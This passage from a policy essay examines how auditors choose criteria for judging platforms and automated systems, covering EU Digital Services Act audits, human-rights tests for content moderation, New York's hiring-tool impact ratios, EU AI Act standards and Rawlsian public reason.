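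*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, by John Albert of the University of Amsterdam, finds the same caution in the auditors' recommendations. Platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risk. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none said that a particular feature should have been assessed. To say so, they would have had to decide how large an impact is "critical".

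### Duties under investigation

EY also gave no conclusion on fourteen provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, because the Commission was investigating the companies. EY argued that it could not be confident in its own evidence because the investigation might find significant evidence to the contrary.

Holznagel finds no legal basis for this. EY said that Meta had cooperated fully, and an auditor's job is to assess the evidence it can get. Article 37(5) does allow auditors to leave out what they could not audit if they explain why. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, had warned that auditors would use this clause to avoid complex questions of value. They were right to expect gaps, although auditors attributed these gaps to an open investigation, not to the difficulty of the question.

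Auditors left these gaps deliberately. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors in many cases not to issue a conclusion on a duty under investigation. The auditors of four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) gave no conclusion on systemic risk for this reason. Albert suggests that auditors worry about liability, since an auditor who passes a platform may face a legal challenge if the Commission later finds a breach.

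That worry is understandable, but it makes the audits least informative where people most want to know the answer.

### Who should interpret the law?

Holznagel's main argument is that the audit criterion is the Act itself, which auditors have to interpret, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with it. The delegated regulation requires auditors to start from the platform's benchmarks, but he thinks this can only mean that they should use compatible metrics. Otherwise they would be checking whether the platform complies with its own interpretation of the law.

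CCIA Europe, which represents platforms, had already argued during the 2023 consultation that many duties were too vague to audit, and that auditors would interpret them differently and produce inconsistent reports. It said that professional standards allow auditors to assess compliance but not to give legal advice. It proposed limiting the early audits to "binary" duties, which a platform clearly either meets or does not, and adding the others as courts and regulators clarified them. Terzis and colleagues report that Google and Booking.com objected to "reasonable assurance", the level of confidence that auditors must reach. Google said that different auditors would apply the standard inconsistently, and Booking.com said that other sectors generally reserve it for highly quantitative matters.

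The platforms are right that some duties are vague. The word "timely" doesn't specify a number of hours, and two competent auditors could choose 24 and 72. CCIA Europe also feared that auditors would protect themselves by reading vague duties very strictly, which would make a positive conclusion almost impossible. In the first reports, most auditors protected themselves by adopting the platform's definition or giving no conclusion, which suggests that this fear was misplaced.

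The argument about legal advice is weaker. An auditor who accepts 72 hours as "timely" has accepted an interpretation of the Act, even if someone else wrote that interpretation. Refusing to interpret makes sense for a binary duty, such as publishing a report by a deadline, but not for a duty to take "proportionate" measures. The delegated regulation also calls for some interpretation by auditors. One recital refers to assessments that require "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation", and Article 14 requires auditors to examine whether measures against systemic risk are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

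The worry about inconsistency is not a reason to prefer company benchmarks either. If every platform defines "timely" for itself, there could be as many definitions as platforms. Three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so criteria written by the auditors would probably have been more consistent. Criteria written by the Commission or a standards body would be more consistent still, and some of the auditors asked for such criteria.

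Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective if auditors interpreted the Act, and compares auditors to lower courts that reach different decisions. He sees this as an advantage, because platforms, auditors and regulators would each have to say what the law requires and could gradually reach a consensus. But a losing party can usually appeal a court's decision, and judges get their authority from the state, while an accounting firm gets its authority from a contract with the platform.

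Terzis and colleagues also warn that the list of systemic risks is so broad that an auditor can interpret the duties to fit its own priorities. They note that AI evaluators' priorities differ widely. METR tests whether a system could copy itself and survive on its own, while the company Fiddler tests for properties such as fairness, privacy and robustness. Both sets of concerns are reasonable, but they would lead to quite different audits of the same platform.

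So Holznagel is right that a verdict on compliance requires an interpretation of the law, but this does not show that the auditor's interpretation should be final. A sensible compromise would be for auditors to state their own reading, compare it with the platform's benchmark and say whether the conclusion depends on the difference. In the 60-hour example, the auditor would report that the platform passes if the limit is 72 hours and fails if it is 48. The Commission or a court could then decide which limit is right. The auditor would still risk liability, but one that has published its assumptions is in a better position than one that has only written "positive".

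### X and its two auditors

FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can work differently under the same rules. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risk, but FTI still reached conclusions on X's systemic-risk duties. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on these duties. They concerned Article 34(2), which lists factors that a risk assessment must cover, and Article 35(1), which covers reducing the risks. FTI wrote that it had "not seen evidence" that X had carried out its assessments "in a robust and effective way".

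FTI could reach most of these findings without a bold interpretation of the Act. According to Albert, it found basic gaps in X's assessment of the effects of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data, all of which the Act explicitly requires platforms to analyse. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but did not produce it. The criterion "the assessment covers every factor on the list" comes almost directly from the statute, and an auditor can check it without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Auditors therefore cannot use the vagueness of Articles 34 and 35 as a reason to avoid judging compliance with them altogether.

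Another of FTI's criticisms required more judgement. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a way of reducing risk. FTI thought X should also have considered whether it increased risk, since more of these posts stay online. X might reasonably answer that deleting them would threaten free expression, which the Act also protects. But FTI asked X only to assess both possible effects of the policy, not to drop it.

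FTI was also more open about some of its criteria. The Act requires terms and conditions to be in clear and plain language. FTI used readability tests to assess X's terms and disclosed the benchmark. A readability score is a crude measure of clarity, but readers of the audit can at least see how FTI judged clarity and disagree.

X did not follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission's investigation was still going on, the scope of the duties was uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round, which was published in late November 2025. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group and followed its advice, so it gave no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating.

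| | FTI, first round | BDO, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the industry group's advice | No | Yes |
| Duties under investigation | Reached conclusions | Withheld conclusions |
| Systemic risk | Negative on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) | No conclusion where the Commission was investigating |

A reader who saw only the second audit would not know that a different auditor had examined the same duties a year earlier and found failings. The change of auditor does not show that X had fixed them.

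X may have replaced its critical auditor with BDO because it could expect BDO to keep quiet. There is no direct evidence of X's motive, and Albert notes that other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect the auditors' independence. But the change still looks suspicious. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and BDO's silence was predictable from its membership of the group.

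Terzis and colleagues had predicted something similar before the first reports came out. They warned that platforms might choose auditors with easy benchmarks, and that a platform and its auditor would settle benchmarks between themselves, year by year. They also noticed that the final regulation, unlike the draft, allows firms that have audited a platform's accounts to audit its compliance with the Act too. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, but a firm doing both kinds of audit could still lose both fees if it displeased the platform.

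The Commission does not have to accept an auditor's view. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules, while its investigation of systemic risk continued. It can use FTI's findings as evidence, although Albert asks whether it still wants to. He also points out that the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold conclusions during an investigation. If they may, and appeals take years, a platform could go a very long time without an audit of its most disputed duties.

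### What a published benchmark reveals

One clear advantage of company-written benchmarks is that outsiders can criticise them once they are public. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but before the audits the public didn't know what Facebook took "frequently" to mean. Holznagel found in EY's report that suspensions start at seven infringements in a year, when Facebook blocks the user regionally for 24 hours.

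Holznagel calls this limit surprisingly friendly to offenders, since someone who posted six manifestly illegal items every year would never reach it. Facebook might answer that a low limit would punish people for honest mistakes, though this is less convincing when the illegality is supposed to be manifest. People can now argue about a specific number. They can also see that Facebook had no definition of "without undue delay" for Article 22(1), which covers reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose notices of illegal content get priority.

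The regulation requires a platform to give auditors its past and present measurements along with its benchmarks, so they can check whether the platform has simply written down what it already does. If nearly all complaints had taken between 60 and 70 hours for years before the platform chose a benchmark of 72, an auditor should suspect that the benchmark describes existing practice. This would not prove that 72 hours is too long, but the auditor should want a better reason for the number.

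Outsiders can also derive their own criteria from the Act, as the campaign groups did when they read Article 38 as requiring a choice that lasts. Criteria are harder to derive from Articles 34 and 35, but anyone can check whether a published risk assessment covers each factor listed in Article 34(2), as FTI did for X. The think tank interface recommended going further and describing systemic risks in a standardised way, through risk scenarios, so that people could compare audits. It criticised using benchmarks and metrics to score how likely or severe a risk is. Its caution seems justified for risks such as harm to civic discourse, where a score of 3 out of 5 would mostly hide a judgement that somebody ought to explain.

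Auditors cannot assess some criteria from documents alone and have to run tests. EY checked one of Facebook's duties by inspecting "a submission" through the system for reporting illegal content and confirming that the sender got a receipt. Holznagel contrasts this with the evaluation of an earlier German law, the Network Enforcement Act, for which testers sent platforms a substantial number of notices and watched how they responded. A single submission can show that a receipt system works, but not how well a platform handles reports in general. To judge that, an auditor would need many reports, including difficult ones, and an independent view of the right response to each.

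### The reports of late 2026

By the third round, companies had a better outside standard for at least one duty, protecting children online, because the Commission had published guidelines on it in July 2025. On 1 December 2026, when some of the year's reports were still to come, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compared their child-protection processes with these guidelines, which they had not done the year before. Meta described the guidelines as "fully integrated". This is Meta's description of its own work, but readers can compare it with a text that Meta did not write.

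Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, which EU officials had called for. The company argued that such checks would push people towards less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Pornhub's argument is partly factual and partly about values. Researchers could study whether age checks drive people to worse sites, for instance by measuring traffic in places that have introduced them. Even with that evidence, someone would still have to decide how much risk to adults' privacy is acceptable in order to keep children out. The Act requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors but does not specify how to weigh that protection against privacy. The decision is not left entirely to the platform, though, because the European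 Commission, in the recitals to its 2023 regulation, tells auditors to assess whether a platform has age-assurance tools and whether they work.

The case also counts against the most pessimistic view of these audits, because it shows that an auditor can reject a company's account of its duties and keep the job. Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after the firm had failed it, and FTI failed it again. But FTI also broke with the rest of the industry over X, so its conduct is weak evidence of how the Big Four would have treated Pornhub.

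A good audit may not change what a platform does. Pornhub, for example, still refuses to introduce the checks. The power to fine belongs to the Commission, which has fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. AliExpress was one of the four services whose auditors gave no conclusion on systemic risk in the first round.

The rules on criteria could still change. Morandini expected the Commission to let auditors experiment first and then promote common standards, as the Act allows. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the whole Act. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several provisions the evaluation will cover, including complaint handling and codes of conduct. Audits are not on the list, but it is not exhaustive. The call closes on 22 January 2027, and the Commission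 aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

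## Criteria taken from law, human rights and technical standards

An auditor who distrusts a company's own definitions can instead take criteria from human rights treaties, anti-discrimination laws or technical standards. Each of these leaves a different part of the work to the auditor.

### The three-part test for restricting speech

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a UN treaty that 170 states had ratified by 2018. Its Article 19 protects freedom of expression, and Article 19(3) lets a state restrict that freedom only under three conditions:

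- Legality: a public rule sets out the restriction, precisely enough for people to know what they may say and for officials not to decide as they please.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- Necessity and proportionality: the restriction serves that aim, no milder measure would do, and the benefit outweighs the burden on expression.

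The treaty binds states, not companies, but David Kaye's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018) proposed that platforms adopt the same conditions. Kaye, who then monitored freedom of expression for the UN, called this "human rights by default". He argued that national laws don't suit companies that want one set of rules for users worldwide, and that the companies' appeals to "community" needs were vague and self-serving. He also argued that following human rights law would put a platform in a stronger position when a government demanded censorship. He wanted platforms to have their automated moderation "rigorously audited".

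Kaye relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard under which companies should respect human rights. Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok have since publicly committed to the principles, so an auditor can at least hold those four companies to that commitment.

### Applying the test to one post

Suppose a user posts a picture of cockroaches captioned with the name of an ethnic group. The post dehumanises the group but does not call for any action. The platform removes it, and an auditor wants to know whether the removal passes the test.

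Legality depends on the platform's rules. A rule against "offensive content" would fail because nobody could predict what it covers, but a published rule against comparing ethnic groups to insects would pass if it were available in a language the user understands.

The removal also needs a legitimate aim. Protecting the group's right to equality counts as protecting "the rights of others", which is a permitted aim. Satisfying advertisers is not one of the permitted aims.

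Necessity and proportionality are harder to assess. The auditor has to ask whether removing the post protects anyone, whether a warning screen or a smaller audience would protect them equally well, and whether the protection is worth the loss of expression. Some of this is factual, and researchers could study whether people who see many such posts become more hostile to the group. But the auditor also has to decide whether a small contribution to a hostile climate is a harm that can justify removing a post, and the text of Article 19(3) does not answer that.

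### How the Oversight Board uses the test

The best record of people applying this test to platforms comes from the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

In April 2025 the Oversight Board ruled on two posts about migrants that were published shortly before elections and that Meta had left up. A Polish political party used a racial slur for Black people in a post with around 170,000 views. A German post called migrants "gang rape specialists". The Board saw no problem with legality as applied to these posts and accepted that Meta's rule had a legitimate aim, but its members split over necessity and proportionality.

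| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | The cumulative effect of many such posts | Likely and imminent violence, discrimination or hostility |
| Milder measures, such as labels | Would not protect people adequately | Are available and preferable |
| The coming elections | Raised the risk of violence and discrimination | Made it more important for voters to see what parties think |
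| Removing the posts | Necessary and proportionate | Neither necessary nor proportionate |

Both sides appealed to the Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance that lists six factors for assessing hate speech, including the speaker, the intent and the likelihood of harm. The majority argued that a company moderating in real time may be more cautious than a state that punishes people, and that allowing all hate speech short of incitement would make Meta's platforms "an intolerable and unsafe place for minorities". The minority replied that the concept of cumulative harm is so elastic that it makes the test meaningless.

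The members were not arguing about the facts of the posts, so a bigger sample would not have helped them agree. The cockroach picture would probably divide them in the same way.

In *Emojis Targeting Black People* (February 2026), the Oversight Board ruled on two more posts, which used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. One was a Brazilian video that likened Barcelona and Real Madrid fighting over Brazilian footballers to two film characters fighting over a monkey. The other was a comment on a video in which a user in Ireland condemned racism. The commenter hoped the situation would "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street.

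The Board found that both posts incited discrimination or hostility and that Meta had to remove them. This finding is easy to accept for the Irish comment but less obvious for the Brazilian video, which didn't ask anyone to do anything. If a dehumanising comparison in a hostile setting is enough for incitement, the cockroach picture may count as incitement too, and the Board could justify removing it without appealing to cumulative harm.

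The Board's threshold may also change over time. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025) criticised other decisions from that spring, on posts about transgender people and on South Africa's apartheid-era flag. According to the commentary, the Board seemed increasingly protective of expression, even in how it applied international law.

### From the test to an audit criterion

The Oversight Board wants auditors to use the test too. Its *Reasonable, Proportionate and Effective* (2025) applies the test to the Digital Services Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, a duty that auditors of large platforms were reluctant to interpret. Auditors would judge whether a measure is "reasonable" partly by legality and legitimate aim, and whether it is "proportionate" by necessity and proportionality. They would examine a platform's measures as a whole and review a sample of individual cases. The Board found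 that most auditors had checked whether a platform followed the right steps, for instance by reading meeting notes, but not whether it had reached the right conclusion.

Parts of the test make good criteria. An auditor can check whether a rule is public, comes with examples and is available in users' own languages. In the April 2025 cases, the Board discovered that Meta had enforced an updated hate speech policy worldwide for many months while publishing it only in US English. An auditor could find a failing like that without taking a view on hate speech.

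The legitimate aim requirement is not straightforward to apply to platforms, because they do different things. Google argues that it may restrict posts on Maps more than results in Search, since people use Maps for accurate information about places. Accuracy is not one of the aims in Article 19(3). The Board tentatively answers that a platform may pursue such an aim if users would reasonably expect it, the rules explain it clearly, and the restriction is non-discriminatory and no more intrusive than necessary, but it says this needs more research.

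Auditors outside the platforms can also use the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives them a standard that no platform wrote. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) assesses moderation algorithms against the treaty's articles on expression, discrimination and due process.

### The objection that the test permits opposite answers

In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, the legal scholar evelyn douek (2021) argues that human rights law constrains platforms much less than its supporters hope. In douek's view, consulting that law would not make a platform's lawyer feel compelled to adopt a different policy in most hard cases, because there are "multiple possible rights-respecting answers". Regional courts and treaties also conflict. The EU's highest court has held that European law may require filters that block certain posts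 at upload, whereas the American Convention on Human Rights forbids censoring speech in advance. A platform could therefore adopt the policy it prefers and describe it in the language of human rights.

Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, replies that all international law becomes concrete through interpretation. For example, interpreters have lowered the threshold for what counts as torture or inhuman treatment over time. She suspects that the complaint about vagueness is partly about who does the interpreting. Benesch (2020), in *But Facebook’s Not a Country*, adds that the Covenant, with two exceptions, was meant to set out a process for making and checking restrictions on speech, not to list forbidden speech.

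Di Stefano is right that vagueness alone is no reason to reject a body of law, but her reply doesn't help an auditor who has to reach a conclusion this year. The April 2025 split is strong evidence for Douek's point, since the people with the most practice in applying the test to posts reached opposite conclusions about the same two posts. Still, a platform fails the test if its rule is secret, if its only aim is profit or if it never considered anything milder than removal. An auditor can report those failures with confidence. If only proportionality is in dispute, the auditor can check the platform's reasons but cannot claim that the treaty determines the result.

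### New York's impact ratio

Anti-discrimination law offers a numerical criterion, which human rights law lacks. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 30 percent of Black women and 50 percent of white women, and no group has a higher rate, the ratio for Black women is 30/50, or 0.6. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The audit of Pymetrics left out the combined figures.

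Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. If half the men and half the women do, the ratio of the shares is a perfect 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the metrics the city proposed for scores, showed that they underestimate bias in a range of theoretical examples.

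The impact ratio doesn't show why groups fare differently, either. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that make decisions about people, also changes only the name on an application and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, the name made the difference. An impact ratio can't show that, because applicants in the two groups may also differ in their qualifications. Even a tool that ignores names completely could have a ratio of 0.6.

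New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the impact ratio but sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws may still apply. The federal four-fifths guideline sets a threshold of 0.8, so a ratio of 0.6 would normally count as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would then have to show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A strength test for firefighters might meet that standard and be lawful despite a low ratio for women.

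The law also leaves the scope of the audit open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the auditor may examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. A tool with a ratio of 0.9 could be part of a process with a ratio of 0.6.

### Whether employers comply

Publishing a ratio without a pass mark could still be useful, since applicants, journalists and regulators could apply their own, but they need the figures first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses a tool the law does not cover or uses no tool at all.

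The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found hardly any violations. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line. Most of the calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

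All 32 companies had published audits, so this comparison probably misses the worst offenders. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Because the complaints line worked so badly, a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers obey the law.

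### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The four-fifths threshold has become less secure. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies have used for nearly 50 years to apply Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Under Title VII, an employment practice can be unlawful because of its disparate impact on a group, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

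On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had interpreted the law unconstitutionally, including in the Uniform Guidelines. Under the opinion, according to a summary on Mondaq, selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and employers would be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". The EEOC had planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review, with final action projected for November 2026, to take effect from January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

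Former agency leaders dispute the Justice Department's reasoning. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they object that decades of Supreme Court decisions have treated the disparate-impact rules as enforceable, while the department's opinion relies on a concurrence that only one justice signed. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, also defends the existing law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the Civil Rights Act sets the right test for any hiring tool, which is whether the tool measures what the job requires. The statute remains in force whoever is right about the Constitution. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their tools, because liability for disparate impact will outlast the Guidelines.

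A tool with a ratio of 0.6 could trigger a federal investigation one year and not another, although neither the tool nor the statute had changed. An auditor who uses the four-fifths threshold should say where it comes from and which version of the rules it reflects. The auditor can still defend 0.8 as a sensible warning level, but needs reasons beyond its past use by federal agencies.

### How standards give content to the AI Act

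The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to turn general duties into checkable requirements. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to manage risks and examine their data for bias, but doesn't specify in detail how. The European Commission has asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that supply this detail. Experts on their joint committee, JTC 21, write the drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them.

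A standard becomes harmonised once the Commission approves it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. Companies may interpret the Act for themselves instead, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, call this "easier said than done". They predicted that standardisation would be "where the real rule-making" happened.

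The draft European standard prEN 18283, on managing bias, is the most important standard for fairness audits. It was still a draft in late 2026, so following it did not yet create a presumption of compliance. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from Germany's standards body, lists an English version dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and bias from the design of algorithms, including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

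That phrase should worry anyone who wants a standard independent of the auditee. If a company's specification doesn't mention disability, its tool could disadvantage disabled applicants without showing any bias the company had called unwanted. The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, so the final standard need not have this gap. But the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, takes a similar approach. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An auditor could therefore confirm that a company follows its own criteria without knowing whether the risk is acceptable.

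The Act also limits what standards can require. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that if the Act requires tests for discrimination only in a system's input data, a standard cannot necessarily demand tests of its outputs. An impact ratio measures outputs, so a standard might then be unable to require one.

### Whether standards bodies may decide

A standard could set the missing levels, for instance by requiring an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The usual objection is that nobody elected the people who write standards. *Standardised bias* describes the resulting dilemma, in which standards bodies can either answer questions of value themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek a consensus that may not exist, since stakeholders' interests diverge.

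Defenders of the system reply that elected legislators wrote the duties and that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission approves it. They add that the process is fairly open. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that all national members and stakeholders can take part in the public enquiry on a draft. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on JTC 21's drafts, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies.

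These replies show that the process has some democratic control, but not that this control is enough for questions of value. The legislators left those questions open, and a right to comment is much weaker than a vote. That right became weaker still in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC decided, as an exceptional measure, that AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. They will address comments from such an enquiry only in the next version of the standard. An equality body that objected to a definition of bias might therefore see the standard published unchanged.

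### Ethical disclosure by default

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a way around the dilemma in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024). They reject letting standards bodies settle questions of value, because the public has too little say in those bodies' work. They also reject following whatever consensus exists, because this can create a false sense of safety and leaves developers to decide what fairness requires. Their third pathway, "ethical disclosure by default", would have standards require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting. People closer to where a system is used would then make the value choices.

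For a hiring tool, such a standard would require the provider to publish impact ratios and error rates for each group, measured in a prescribed way, but would not define a ratio of 0.8 as fair. City councils choosing software for their own recruitment could then set their own priorities and answer to their voters for them. One council might care most about qualified applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects, while another might insist on a minimum impact ratio.

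This division of labour is attractive, but the standard still contains value choices. Whoever decides which groups and errors to report also decides which complaints people can support with evidence. If a standard omits disability, a council that cares about it will have no figures to use.

Local Law 144 attempts to require disclosure without a pass mark. It differs somewhat from what Laux and colleagues had in mind, but its record suggests two further conditions for this approach. Somebody has to check that companies disclose what they should, which New York's enforcers mostly failed to do. The people who receive the figures also need the power to act on them. A council can refuse to buy a tool, but a job applicant who reads that the ratio is 0.6 can do little except apply elsewhere. When the local decision-maker is a private employer, it may prefer a cheap tool to a fair one, and disclosure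 alone gives applicants no say in that choice.

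## Justifying a standard to people with different values

An auditor can take a criterion from a company, a statute or a technical standard, but people affected by the system may still reject that criterion. Citing its source won't persuade someone who thinks its writers had no right to set it. Political philosophers have long faced the same problem with laws, which bind people who voted against them and still think them wrong.

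Public reason requires a rule to be justifiable to everyone it binds, whether or not they actually consent to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this view between requiring everyone's consent and binding people to a standard simply because it is correct. Requiring everyone's consent would let any one person veto a standard, and if correctness were enough, people would go on arguing about which standard was correct.

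### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

The American philosopher John Rawls gave this idea its best-known form in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that intelligent, well-meaning people would always disagree about morality and religion, and he listed six causes, which he called the burdens of judgement. All six affect content moderation, though the examples here are not his:

- Evidence is complex and conflicting. Studies may disagree about whether online abuse leads to violence.
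- People weigh the same considerations differently. Two people can value both satire and safety but rank them in opposite orders.
- Concepts are vague. Some posts are clearly abuse, and many are borderline.
- Experience shapes judgement. Someone who has received death threats may read a joke differently from someone whom a government has censored.
- There are different kinds of considerations on each side. It is hard to compare a victim's fear with a journalist's freedom.
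- No institution has room for every value. The same rules cannot be ideal for both a support group and a comedy club.

Rawls calls people reasonable if they accept the burdens of judgment, propose fair terms of cooperation, and keep to those terms as long as others do. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes his principle of legitimacy, under which power is legitimate only if its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. People should defend those essentials with public reasons, such as equal basic rights or uncontroversial science, not with the doctrines of one religion or philosophy.

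A doctrine can be true and still fail this test. The philosopher David Estlund argues, for example, that even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that Catholics may force atheists to obey Catholic doctrine.

### Binns's argument

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies this idea to automated decisions. His main example is a bank whose software turns down a loan application. The bank is accountable to the applicant if it has to justify the decision and may face a sanction when the justification is inadequate. The argument runs as follows:

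1. Every automated decision depends on assumptions about knowledge and morality. The bank assumes, for instance, that correlations in past data are good evidence about this applicant, and that it is fair to judge the applicant by how similar people behaved.
2. Reasonable people dispute both kinds of assumption.
3. If the bank's standards always prevailed, accountability would be a rubber stamp. If the applicant's always prevailed, someone with unusual views could block even an accurate and responsible system.
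4. The bank should therefore justify its system by standards that all reasonable people could accept.

The first two steps are hard to deny. Some online lenders have judged applicants partly by how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly, and people can easily disagree about whether that is sound or fair. Step 4 does not strictly follow from step 3, because there may be no standard that all reasonable people could accept. Binns calls public reason "a partial answer", which seems right.

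The requirement to give reasons that everyone could accept applies to complaints as well as decisions. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a developer removes that bias from a tenant-scoring tool. Tenants who lose their old advantage have no good complaint, because not everyone could accept their religion as a reason to favour them.

Binns argues that public reasons are still worth asking for when a democratic legislature has already regulated the system. Legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, he argues, and having to give reasons makes an organisation spell out its goals. This is useful for audits because a platform that defines "timely" as 72 hours would have to justify the number to its users.

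### Two moderation rules

Suppose a platform is considering two rules. A blasphemy rule would remove posts that mock sacred figures, on the grounds that mockery offends God. An abuse rule would remove posts that abuse people for their religion, on the grounds that constant abuse stops them from taking part in public discussion as equals.

The blasphemy rule fails Binns's test, since neither an atheist nor a believer in a different God has reason to accept the argument for it. Its supporters could argue instead that mockery hurts believers' feelings. Anyone can understand that reason, but it would also justify removing much of what religious people want to say, since some atheists are offended by sermons about hell and some believers are offended by other religions' claims about God.

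The abuse rule is easier to justify because Christians, Muslims and atheists can all value equal participation without giving up their own beliefs, and the rule protects all of them. The argument for it also depends on the factual claim that abuse drives people away, which researchers can test. If that claim were false, the platform would need a different argument.

The argument for a rule also affects how an auditor should label posts. A cartoon that mocks a prophet breaks the blasphemy rule, but it breaks the abuse rule only if it also attacks believers, for instance by drawing them as vermin. If an auditor asked labellers to mark everything "offensive to religion" and measured the filter's recall against those labels, the auditor would accidentally be holding the filter to the blasphemy rule.

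### When several standards survive

Equal participation doesn't settle whether the filter should catch 70 or 90 percent of abusive posts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways public reason can be incomplete. It is indeterminate if it gives no clear answer, and inconclusive if it supports several answers without showing which is best. In disputes about thresholds, public reason is often inconclusive.

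Stone and Mittelstadt argue, against Binns, that public reason may be too incomplete to guide the design of automated systems. Rawls mostly confined public reason to constitutional essentials, where he thought it could answer most questions. People who design automated systems face much more detailed questions, such as how to weigh wrongly jailing someone against wrongly releasing someone else. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason may still be complete enough for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, or for groups that share many beliefs, such as members of a profession.

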